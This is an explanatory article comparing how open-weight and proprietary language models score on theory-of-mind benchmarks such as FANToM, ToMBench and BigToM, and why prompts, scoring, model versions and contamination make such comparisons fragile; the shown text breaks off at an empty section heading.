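# Open-weight and proprietary language models on theory-of-mind tests: what the comparisons can and cannot show

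## Theory-of-mind tests, open-weight models and proprietary models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and researchers studying children soon adopted it. Psychologists have since devised dozens of tests for it, many of them short written stories followed by a question.

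Since 2023, researchers have given these stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the models are proprietary, so people can use them only through the owner's website or programming interface. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it. Several studies tested both kinds side by side, and the proprietary models usually scored higher. Whether this means they were better at reasoning about minds depends on the test questions, how the researchers scored the answers, and exactly what they were running.

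### The tests

The best-known test is the Sally-Anne story. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues gave children and language models a version in which Sally has a box and Anne has a basket, both on a table in front of them. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to her own basket. When Sally returns, where will she look for the ball?

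The right answer is the box. Sally did not see the move, so she still believes the ball is where she left it. Someone who answers "the basket" has given the ball's real location and ignored what Sally knows. In a false-belief test like this one, a character's belief no longer matches the facts, and the person taking the test must say what the character believes or will do. Children usually begin to pass such tests between ages three and five, according to Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?*, which cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies.

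A right answer to this one question is weak evidence, because a respondent could get it by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong, or by always picking the first place mentioned. The true-belief control addresses this with a matched story in which the character knows of the change. Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the ball, so the right answer becomes the basket and both shortcuts fail.

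Some studies build the control differently. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which the second character moves a different object, so the first character's belief stays true. This detects respondents who repeat the last location in the story, but not those who always name the original hiding place, which is the right answer in both versions.

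Questions can also involve one mental state inside another. "Where does Anne think that Sally will look?" is a second-order question because it is about a belief about a belief; the order is the number of nested mental states. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) reprints the second-order story from van Duijn and colleagues' study. In the story, an ice cream van is by a fountain, and Anne runs home for her wallet. The ice cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings, then meets Anne and tells her too, without Sally's knowledge. Sally goes to Anne's house and learns that Anne has gone to buy ice cream. The correct answer to "Where does Sally think Anne went?" is the fountain, although the van is at the swings and Anne knows it. Children manage second-order reasoning at about age six or seven.

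Another common false-belief test uses a misleading container instead of a moved object. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the question is what Sam believes is inside. Psychologists call this the unexpected contents task and call the Sally-Anne type the unexpected transfer task.

Strachan and colleagues' battery added four tests that go beyond false belief:

- **Faux pas.** Someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, when Jill has just bought them, and the key question is whether Lisa knew that they were new.
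- **Hinting.** A character makes an indirect request, such as remarking on the heat to someone who is standing by a closed window. The respondent has to say what the speaker means and what the speaker wants done.
- **Irony.** A character makes a remark that is either sincere or ironic, and the respondent has to work out whether the speaker believes it.
- **Strange stories.** A character says or does something that is not literally true, and the respondent explains why. In one item a girl who had hoped for a rabbit unwraps a pile of books and says that she is delighted. A good answer mentions her parents' feelings.

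Psychologists designed all of these tests for people, and researchers dispute whether the tests measure the same ability in a language model. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) raised this doubt early on.

### How a language model takes a test

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. To give a model the test, a researcher sends the story and the question as the opening text, called the prompt, and records the answer.

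Researchers can get scorable answers from a model in different ways. They can let it write freely and have people grade the answers, as Strachan and colleagues did. Five experimenters coded the responses in that study, with a fifth of the sessions coded twice, and the coders initially agreed on over 95% of the double-coded items. Researchers can also have the model choose from set options. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) put two possible answers under each story and asked for one of them in a fixed format.

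Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words instead of its written answer. Ullman describes this method for the popcorn bag. The prompt ends mid-sentence, with "She believes that the bag is full of", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, assigned 99% to "chocolate" and 0% to "popcorn", which counts as a pass.

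A researcher who has only the text a model produces can estimate the probability of each completion by sampling repeatedly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) had GPT-4 complete each prompt of a worked example 1,000 times and counted the words. In a control story where Sam has looked inside the bag, the completion was "popcorn" 88.5% of the time and "chocolate" 11.5%, a split that a single answer would not have shown.

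A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature favors the most likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should in principle always give the same answer, but Kosinski still saw small variations. Gandhi and colleagues also used 0, whereas Strachan and colleagues ran their open-weight models at 0.7 and repeated each test in 15 separate sessions.

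Prompts also differ in whether they contain no worked example (zero-shot) or one (one-shot). The example in Gandhi and colleagues' one-shot prompt is a story in which monkeys tear a fisherman's net while he is away from his boat, followed by a question about his belief and the correct option. A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer. Some newer models, usually called reasoning models, write one without being asked because their developers trained them to. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe that training as a step added to ordinary training.

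Many models also accept a system message, which gives standing instructions before the user's first message. Gandhi and colleagues put their test instructions there for chat-based models. Strachan and colleagues used the system message "You are a helpful AI assistant" for their open-weight models and put the test items in the conversation.

The simplest score is the share of questions answered correctly, but a respondent who always assumes a false belief gets every false-belief story right. A joint score avoids this problem by counting a story as correct only if the model answers every matched version correctly. Gandhi and colleagues asked GPT-4 what a character would do, using a zero-shot prompt and without stating the character's initial belief. It answered correctly on 98% of the true-belief versions, 81% of the false-belief versions, and both versions for 79% of the stories. Guessing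 between two options gives 50% on either version alone and 25% on the pair.

Kosinski's rule is stricter. Each of the 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. Each of these eight stories comes with one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly. If it had a 50% chance of getting each question right, it would solve a task once in 65,536 tries on average. A score of 75% under this rule is therefore much harder to reach than 75% under a plain count of correct answers.

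### Base models and chat models

Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text so that it can continue a given passage. The result is a base model. A base model may answer a question, but it may just as well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Further training turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions and answers in conversation. Keller and Eisenmann describe training on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and on people's ratings of the model's own outputs, which developers use to make the preferred kind of response more likely.

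Base models are hard to test with the same questions as chat models. Van Duijn and colleagues gave their chat models roughly the same questionnaire as the children, but for the base models they turned the questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". They also asked each model to explain its answer. The base models strayed from the task so often that the researchers gave them the correct answer before asking for an explanation.

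### What openness lets a researcher see

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the models discussed here have billions of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source", but the OECD argues in a paper on openness in AI that this term comes from software and does not fit AI well. Researchers can run and alter an open-weight model, but they cannot look up what text it learned from unless the developer also publishes the training data. A fully open model, such as EleutherAI's Pythia or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, also comes with its training data. The Llama models in most of the theory-of-mind comparisons are open-weight only.

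| What a researcher can inspect | Open-weight model | Fully open model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes | Yes | No; often not even their number |
| Word probabilities | All of them | All of them | Only those the owner's interface returns; otherwise estimates from repeated sampling |
| Training data | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Version | A saved copy stays the same | A saved copy stays the same | The owner decides what runs; a dated snapshot helps for as long as the owner offers it |

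Access to a model's parameters allows experiments that are otherwise impossible. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), researchers found patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to different characters' beliefs, then altered those patterns to test whether they contribute to the model's social reasoning. Basic facts about proprietary models can be missing. For example, Van Duijn and colleagues had to take the sizes of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 from secondary sources.

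The training data also matter because a model may have been trained on the test story or a close copy, a problem called contamination. The Sally and Anne story, for example, has been in print since 1985. Researchers can search for it directly only in a fully open model, whose training data are public. An open-weight model that doesn't release its data is nearly as hard to check for contamination as a proprietary one.

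A product name such as "GPT-4" covers a series of models over time, while a snapshot is one dated, fixed version. Gandhi and colleagues named the snapshot they used, gpt-4-0314, from 14 March 2023. Strachan and colleagues called the GPT models "closed, evolving systems" and included open-weight models for reproducibility. But a name like "LLaMA-65B" does not fully specify what was tested either. Researchers often reach an open-weight model through a host, a company or server that runs it for them, and hosts can configure it differently. Many people also run a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory and can give different answers from the original. Gandhi and colleagues used a quantised copy of LLaMA. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes; at around five bits it takes up a little over 40 and fits on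 the single graphics card they used.

### The models in the comparisons

Most of the comparisons that started this discussion involve a few models from 2023. The proprietary models were OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, released in the spring and in July. The open-weight models were Meta's LLaMA, a set of base models with up to 65 billion parameters, released in February. The earliest comparisons of GPT-4 with LLaMA therefore also compared a chat model with a base model, in addition to any difference in openness.

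Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time including chat versions. Strachan and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and reported mainly on the largest, because the smaller ones too often failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3 came out in April 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports results for its 70-billion-parameter version and GPT-4 on Kosinski's stories, with multiple-choice questions instead of unfinished sentences. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024, with up to 405 billion parameters.

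None of these models is near the state of the art now. Developers have replaced the proprietary ones several times, and the lead among open-weight models has passed from Meta to Chinese developers. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones. Researchers have also changed which models they test. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude*, from October 2026, covers Claude, GPT, Gemini and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, but no Llama model.

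## What the published comparisons report and what is inferred from them

### FANToM in 2023 and again in 2026

Written stories often give the answer away by stating that a character did not see something. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go, and the reader has to infer what each person missed. In one, Linda's friends hear about her new golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee, and Kailey then rejoins the group. The model has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, and the right answer is that Kailey does not know.

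Each piece of missed information comes with six kinds of question. Two are about what the absent character believes, one answered in free text and the other by choosing between two answers. Two are about who could answer a factual question, and two are about who knows a given fact. In each of these pairs, one question is answered with a list of names and the other with yes or no for every character. All six depend on who was there when the information came up, so a model that had worked this out should get them all right. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated a joint score called "All", which counts a set only if the model gets every kind of question right except the free-text belief question.

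GPT-4's lead over Llama-2 Chat 70B on this score ranged from 0.3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the snapshot and the month it was tested. Llama scored 0.3%. In June 2023, gpt-4-0613 scored 12.3%, but when Kim and colleagues ran it again in October, it scored 4.1%. A snapshot three months older, gpt-4-0314, scored 0.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 0.1%, both close to Llama's score.

The ranking also changes with the kind of question. On yes-or-no questions about whether a given character knew a fact, Llama-2 Chat 70B scored 80.4 and gpt-4-0314 scored 76.3. On questions offering a choice between two beliefs, where guessing gives 50%, gpt-4-0314 scored 39.0% and Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 58.5%. Kim and colleagues had designed the wrong answers to share more words with the conversation than the right ones, which probably led gpt-4-0314 to choose them. It had the best score of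 any model on plain factual questions, so it was not simply misreading the conversations.

Asking for a chain of thought raised gpt-4-0613's score to 26.6% in June, but Llama 2's only to 0.4%. Flan-T5-XL, an open-weight model from Google, had the highest model score in the study, rising from 0.1% to 53.7% after Kim and colleagues trained it on other FANToM conversations. Because this training was disclosed, readers know not to take the score as evidence that Flan-T5-XL has a better theory of mind than GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check whether a proprietary model had similar training.

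The human score of 87.5% comes from 11 computer science students, who together got 28 of 32 question sets right. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had an easier task, because Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions, which they thought would be redundant for people. A student therefore had to get three kinds of question right, while a model had to get five right.

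In 2026 a researcher gave 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets to newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is open-weight, was less than 8 points behind GPT-5.5, and both were well short of the students. The old and new scores are not strictly comparable, because a language model, gpt-5.4-nano, marked the new answers, whereas Kim and colleagues used text matching and similarity measures. If the newer models reasoned before answering, as most now do, the fairer 2023 comparison is GPT-4's 26.6% with a chain of thought.

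Some much higher scores on FANToM come from marking each question separately. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports up to 97.5% on 324 belief questions, using a special reasoning method. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports an average of 80.0% across individual questions and treats consistency across all the questions on one conversation as a separate capability.

### ToMBench, 2024

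FANToM tests only whether models can track who knows what, using many kinds of question. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) cover a wider range in *ToMBench*, whose 2,860 multiple-choice questions span eight kinds of task, including false belief, faux pas, hinting and strange stories. They wrote the stories themselves, in Chinese, so that they would not be in the models' training data. They then translated the stories into English with gpt-4-0613 and checked the translations by hand.

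The best model, GPT-4-1106, averaged 75.3% on the Chinese version. Twenty graduate students, who also worked in Chinese, averaged 85.4%, or 86.1% when Chen and colleagues grouped the questions by ability instead of by task. Both GPT-4 snapshots scored at least 10 points higher than both GPT-3.5 snapshots. Qwen-14B-Chat, an open-weight model from Alibaba, came within 3 points of GPT-3.5 in either language. LLaMA2-13B-Chat scored much lower, with 41.0% in Chinese and 46.8% in English.

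These scores do not divide neatly between open-weight and proprietary models. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both proprietary, and the gap between Qwen and LLaMA2, both open-weight, are each far wider than the gap between GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Qwen's lead over LLaMA2 also varies by language, from 18 points in Chinese to only 10 in English, which made up most of LLaMA2's training text. The English scores of two successive GPT-4 snapshots differ by 4.5 points, more than the gap between Qwen and GPT-3.5.

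Chen and colleagues asked most models each question five times with the options shuffled, and counted the most frequent answer. They asked the GPT-4 snapshots each question only once, because a pilot had shown that the order of the options hardly affected them. If that is right, the difference in procedure had too little effect on the scores to explain a 10-point lead.

Average accuracy also makes the models look closer to people than a stricter count does. When a story counted only if every question about it was right, the students' scores dropped by 13.6 points and the models' by at least 20. That widened the gap between the students and the best model from 10.1 to 16.2 points.

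The average combines very uneven results. GPT-4-1106 did better than the students on false-belief questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many similar stories already in print and the fixed template they follow. The model did very poorly on questions about pretending. In one of these, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station with no plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground, and the question is what it might be imitating. It cannot be imitating a flower, since it does not know what one is. People got 93.3% of such questions right, whereas on the English version GPT-4-1106 got 26.7% and GPT-4-0613 got 3.3%.

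### Three story tests in 2025

By 2025 there were many more models to compare. Du, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models*, wanted to improve the social reasoning of open-weight models, and for comparison they measured how a wide range of models did without their method. They used three sets of stories, mostly about people moving objects around:

- ToMi, from 2019, has short stories padded with irrelevant facts. Isla is in the porch when Jack moves a tangerine from a basket to a suitcase, and the question is where Isla thinks Jack will look for it.
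- Hi-ToM has longer stories and deeper nesting. In one, five people leave a bedroom one after another, some of them moving a persimmon first. The model has to pick, from 15 containers, the one where Hannah thinks William thinks the persimmon is.
- ExploreToM adds secret moves, private messages and witnesses who get distracted.

The open-weight Llama-3.1-405B beat GPT-4o on two of the three tests, scoring 77.3% to 74.0% on ToMi and 68.7% to 56.7% on ExploreToM. GPT-4o led on Hi-ToM, 70.0% to 68.0%. Nearly all the scores match multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests that each test had 300 questions. If so, chance could easily produce a difference of 2 or 3 points, and only the 12-point lead on ExploreToM is much evidence of a difference between the models.

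Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 all beat both GPT-4o and the open-weight model on all three tests. So the open-weight model looks level with or ahead of proprietary models if GPT-4o represents them, but clearly behind if a Claude model does.

The choice of open-weight model matters just as much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.3% on ToMi, 5 points below GPT-5, and 78.0% on ExploreToM, almost 16 points below. Its 77.3% on Hi-ToM may be an underestimate, because Du and colleagues set a maximum length of 8,192 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 used 7,710 on average. The limit may well have cut off some of its answers.

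Du and colleagues report results for Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised its score from 64.3% to 81.3% on ToMi and from 56.3% to 88.0% on Hi-ToM, but only from 70.7% to 74.3% on ExploreToM. On ToMi and Hi-ToM, this made more difference than the choice between Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. Du and colleagues give no human scores, so their results rank the models but don't show how any of them compares with people.

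### Newer benchmarks in 2026

In the largest recent comparison, the best open-weight models scored about as well as a leading proprietary one. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 8,513 multiple-choice items from 46 kinds of task, in Chinese and English. The Llama 2 chat models scored between 45% and 55%. GPT-5.1 scored above 80%, and the open-weight Qwen3-235B did about as well or slightly better.

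Tong and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to expand a small set of test items that experts had prepared. Where its answer disagreed with the human annotators', an expert revised the item or dropped it. If anything, this should have favoured GPT-5.1, so it does not explain Qwen's result. The instructions might explain it, because every model had to reply directly with the letter of an option, which could lower the score of a model that does better when it reasons first.

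Open-weight and proprietary models shared some weaknesses. The median score on tasks about what another person can perceive was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the older kinds of task, most questions were so easy for the models that average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%, which makes it hard to tell from these tasks which model is better.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) examined more than models' final answers. For 895 stories from ToMBench, they asked models to write out each character's beliefs, including beliefs about what other characters believe. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model can correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but still miss that Bob believes Alice also thinks the ball is there.

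The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 at extracting the beliefs, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra ones. When the beliefs were supplied and the model only had to classify them, the best accuracy was 86.0%. Bawatneh and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the reference answers after comparing candidate models' answers with human annotations of 21 stories. A model that describes beliefs the way Claude does may therefore have an advantage.

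### The scores side by side

The table gives the main results in order of date. Scores from different tests are not comparable with each other.

| Test and year | Model and version | Access | Score (%) | Human baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM "All", 2023 | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, June) | Proprietary | 12.3 | 87.5 |
| | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, October) | Proprietary | 4.1 | 87.5 |
| | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | Proprietary | 0.6 | 87.5 |
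| | Llama-2 Chat 70B | Open-weight | 0.3 | 87.5 |
| ToMBench, 2024 (Chinese / English) | GPT-4-1106 | Proprietary | 75.3 / 74.0 | 85.4 (Chinese) |
| | GPT-4-0613 | Proprietary | 73.5 / 69.5 | 85.4 (Chinese) |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | Proprietary | 59.7 / 59.5 | 85.4 (Chinese) |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | Proprietary | 59.8 / 57.5 | 85.4 (Chinese) |
| | Qwen-14B-Chat | Open-weight | 59.3 / 56.7 | 85.4 (Chinese) |
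| | LLaMA2-13B-Chat | Open-weight | 41.0 / 46.8 | 85.4 (Chinese) |
| ToMi / Hi-ToM / ExploreToM, 2025 | GPT-5 | Proprietary | 98.3 / 96.0 / 93.7 | None |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Proprietary | 97.3 / 96.7 / 81.7 | None |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 88.0 / 83.7 / 75.0 | None |
| | GPT-4o | Proprietary | 74.0 / 70.0 / 56.7 | None |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 93.3 / 77.3 / 78.0 | None |
| | Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Open-weight | 81.3 / 88.0 / 74.3 | None |
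| | Llama-3.1-405B | Open-weight | 77.3 / 68.0 / 68.7 | None |
| CogToM, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | Above 80 | None |
| | Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | Level with GPT-5.1 or higher | None |
| FANToM "All", 2026 sample | GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 67.4 | 87.5 (from 2023) |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | Above 60 | 87.5 (from 2023) |

### Which models researchers test

In the wider literature, the proprietary model has usually been one of OpenAI's. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines, 49 of which included experiments on language models. Of those 49, 42 tested GPT models and 25 tested open-weight models, so at least 18 tested both. Only 8 tested any other model accessed through an API, a category that includes Claude.

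A general finding about proprietary models would require tests of models from more companies. Only 17 of the 49 papers compared models with people.

### From a higher score to a better theory of mind

Most of these researchers were not asking about openness. Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models match people, and concluded that they did not. Tong and colleagues do sort their models into open and closed, and they conclude that the gap between the two is narrowing. A reader who sees a proprietary model at the top of a table can easily go a step further and conclude that proprietary models have a better theory of mind. Written out in full, that argument needs six premises:

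1. Both models took the same test.
2. Each score belongs to a fixed system, which the name in the table identifies.
3. The score reflects the ability, and not a habit of answering or a flaw in the marking.
4. Openness explains the difference, as opposed to size, training or release date.
5. The stories were new to both models.
6. The questions require theory of mind.

The premise about openness is needed only for the general conclusion. Without it, the other five premises could still support a narrower claim, such as that GPT-5 had a better theory of mind than Llama-3.1-405B. If any of those five is false, the narrower claim also loses its support, though it might still be true, because a faulty comparison can hide a real difference as well as create a false one.

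Comparing models' scores assumes that the models took the same test. This is false if they got different questions, as van Duijn and colleagues' base and chat models did, or different instructions or numbers of attempts. An identical prompt can also be unfair. If one model loses points because it ignores the required answer format, its score partly measures how well it follows instructions. Gandhi and colleagues' BigToM stories show how much the wording of a prompt can matter.

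Drawing conclusions about a model from its score assumes that the model's name refers to a fixed system. The two FANToM scores for gpt-4-0613 differ either because something behind the name changed between June and October or because the same system gives very different results from one run to the next. In both cases, a single score is a poor guide. The assumption also fails if the name leaves out something that affects the answers. "GPT-4o" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" each cover more than one snapshot, and "Qwen3-32B" leaves unclear whether reasoning was on.

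A model can score points without following the story. In many FANToM conversations, the correct belief is that the character does not know, so a model that often gives this answer will do well on the belief questions even if it has not understood the conversation. With a chain of thought, the open-weight Falcon Instruct 40B scored 72.1% on the free-text belief questions, above GPT-4's 66.7%, but 0.0% on "All". Kim and colleagues warn that their similarity measure can count nonsense as correct.

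A model can also lose points it deserves because of how its answers are marked. In one FANToM conversation, Collin tells Elena about a family tradition. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition. In the 2026 re-run, a model answered that Collin thinks Nina does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is a reasonable reading. Kosinski's study and the study by Strachan and colleagues used different scoring rules again, so the same answers could earn different scores there.

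Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers, so GPT-4 would have scored the same if OpenAI had released its weights. Openness can therefore explain a difference in scores only through something that tends to go with it, such as possible higher spending by companies on models whose weights they keep private. This explanation would be wrong if proprietary and open-weight models of similar size, training and date scored alike, and the gap in the published tables came from comparing a large new model with a small old one.

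The comparisons assume that the test stories are new to the models. If a model saw them in training, it could recall the answers instead of working them out. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test, both produced something very close to the original. Contamination matters most for a ranking when one model has seen more of the test than the other. If both had seen all of it, the ranking might still be correct, but high scores would no longer show that either model could handle a new story.

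**Questions that require theory of mind.** A short computer program could answer many ToMi questions by noting where the object was when each character last left the room. A language model that does the same will score well on ToMi but may still fail on stories about a misunderstanding or a hurtful remark. Whether this kind of tracking counts as a simple form of theory of mind is partly a matter of definition. If the questions can be answered without attributing any belief to anyone, they do not require theory of mind, and the model with the higher score may just be better at keeping track of objects.

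## How the prompt changes the gap

The argument's first premise is that both models took the same test. BigToM, which Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023, is useful for checking this premise because they gave six models the same stories under four prompts and published all the scores. Five of the models were proprietary, and the sixth was Meta's LLaMA-65B. On one kind of question, GPT-4 led LLaMA by 34 points with one prompt and by 90 with another. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude 1.3 ranged from 3 to 52 points.

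### How BigToM works

Gandhi and colleagues wanted many stories in which they could change one fact at a time. They started from a causal template, a list of slots that depend on one another: what a character wants, sees and believes, an event that changes the situation, whether the character notices the event, and what the character would do in either case. GPT-4 then wrote one sentence for each slot.

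In one story, Noor is a barista whose customer has asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk and believes it contains oat milk. While she is busy with something else, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The true-belief control and the false-belief test differ only in the last sentence, where Noor sees the swap in the control but not in the test.

GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, each of which yields 25 versions of its story, for a total of 5,000 items. The main results come from three kinds of question. A forward-belief question asks what the character now believes, for example whether Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. A forward-action question asks what the character will do, so the model has to infer the belief first. In one story, Mei, a pearl diver, has spotted a promising oyster when an octopus opens it and reveals that it is empty. She will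 look for another oyster if she notices, and otherwise dive for this one. A backward-belief question requires the model to infer the belief from the action. The story leaves out whether Mei noticed and says that she dives for the oyster, and the model has to say whether she believes it contains a pearl.

Each question also appears both with and without the sentence stating the character's initial belief. Further controls replace the important event with an irrelevant one. For example, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte, and the milk stays the same.

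For the human baseline, 20 people recruited online read instructions and an example, then answered the versions that state the initial belief. Even they found backward belief hard, answering 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief ones correctly. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the stories, since Mei might have found out about the oyster in a way the story doesn't mention.

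GPT-4 wrote the test and then took it, which could have given it an advantage. As a check, Claude 2 filled in 30 more templates. Across all the questions, GPT-4 scored 86.1% on its own stories and 85.8% on Claude 2's, while Claude 2 scored 67.5% on its own and 70.8% on GPT-4's. Neither model did much better on its own stories, but 30 templates are too few to rule out an advantage on any single kind of question.

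### Four prompts and four gaps

The zero-shot prompt asked for the letter of an option, in an answer of at most one sentence. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning first. The one-shot prompt added one example, a story about Kofi, a fisherman whose net is torn by monkeys, along with the right answer. The one-shot chain-of-thought prompt also included the reasoning that leads to that answer.

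The table gives joint scores (both versions right) on forward action when the story doesn't state the initial belief.

| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 1.3 (%) | LLaMA-65B (%) | GPT-4's lead over Claude 1.3 (points) | GPT-4's lead over LLaMA-65B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79 | 27 | 45 | 52 | 34 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 87 | 41 | 10 | 46 | 77 |
| One-shot | 98 | 88 | 49 | 10 | 49 |
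| One-shot chain of thought | 100 | 97 | 10 | 3 | 90 |

With the plain zero-shot prompt, LLaMA, the open-weight model, beat Claude 1.3 by 18 points. It also beat Claude 2, which scored 34%, and GPT-3.5, which scored 17%. A comparison using only that prompt would have ranked LLaMA second, behind GPT-4. But with the one-shot chain-of-thought prompt, Claude 1.3 beat LLaMA by 87 points.

LLaMA's zero-shot lead over Claude, 18 points on 200 stories, is too large to put down to chance, but it is poor evidence of a better theory of mind. LLaMA got 47% of the false-belief versions right, about what guessing between two options would give. Claude got 28% right because it usually predicted what a character who knew of the change would do. A model that got every true-belief version right and guessed on the false-belief versions would have a joint score of about 50%, slightly above LLaMA's. LLaMA also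 did little better than guessing on the control stories in which nothing relevant happens. It chose the right action 53% to 56% of the time, while GPT-4 almost always did.

Adding one example to the prompt raised Claude 1.3's score from 27% to 88%. It seems more likely that Claude could already make the inference, but didn't with the zero-shot prompt, than that it learned a shortcut from the example. The example concerns a false belief, and learning to favour the option that fits a character who has missed something would have lowered Claude's score on the true-belief versions, where it still got 96% right. Claude also could not just copy the answer, because the example asks about a belief and the test questions ask about an action.

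The gap also differs for the other kinds of question. On backward belief without a stated initial belief, GPT-4 and LLaMA tied at 40% zero-shot. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, Claude 2 scored 43% and GPT-4 scored 38%. On zero-shot forward belief, GPT-4's lead over Claude 1.3 grew from 16 points to 31 when the story stated the initial belief. Most of the models did worse when it was stated. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the models keep answering with the stated belief even after the character has seen the change.

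The main pattern also appears in the results for the Claude-written stories. On forward action, GPT-4 led Claude 2 by 27 points with the zero-shot prompt, but both scored 94% with the one-shot chain-of-thought prompt.

### Why the treatment was unequal

LLaMA-65B was a base model, while GPT-4 and Claude were chat models. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, such as to reason first and then answer in a set format. Base models have no particular training to do this and process the instruction as text to continue. This difference matters when comparing the effects of prompts. The section on openness covers whether chat training explains score differences in general.

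LLaMA's scores with a chain of thought suggest that its problem was following the instructions. It got 31% of the true-belief versions right and 19% of the false-belief ones. The correct option switches between the two versions, so a model that always chose the same option would average 50%. LLaMA averaged 25%. Most likely, it often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it kept writing or ignored the format. Such failures count as wrong answers about the character.

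Gandhi and colleagues also worded their chain-of-thought prompts differently for text models, which would include LLaMA, and for chat models. Only the chat version included an instruction to always pick an option and never reply that there was not enough information. That could matter a good deal. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) tested models on long computer-generated stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4's most common error was to reply that it did not have enough information, which would have scored zero on BigToM.

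The missing sentence probably doesn't explain LLaMA's collapse by itself. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an older model without a chat format, presumably got the text wording too, and it still answered 97% of the true-belief versions correctly with a chain of thought. Unlike LLaMA, it had been trained to follow instructions. LLaMA was also the only model run as a quantised copy. The full model wasn't run, so the number of points lost to quantisation is unknown.

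Claude scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 100% when Gandhi and colleagues included a worked example in the prompt. The example reasons that Kofi repaired the net last night, so he believed it was fixed; the monkeys tore it while he was away; and he did not see them, so his belief stays the same. A model can solve Noor's story by keeping these sentences and replacing the net with the milk. Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the pattern is enough to solve most of the items, and note that the human participants had an example but no demonstration of how to reason. The two models' high scores may therefore reflect copying a method more than finding one, although LLaMA scored only 10% with the same worked reasoning to copy.

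### Small changes of format

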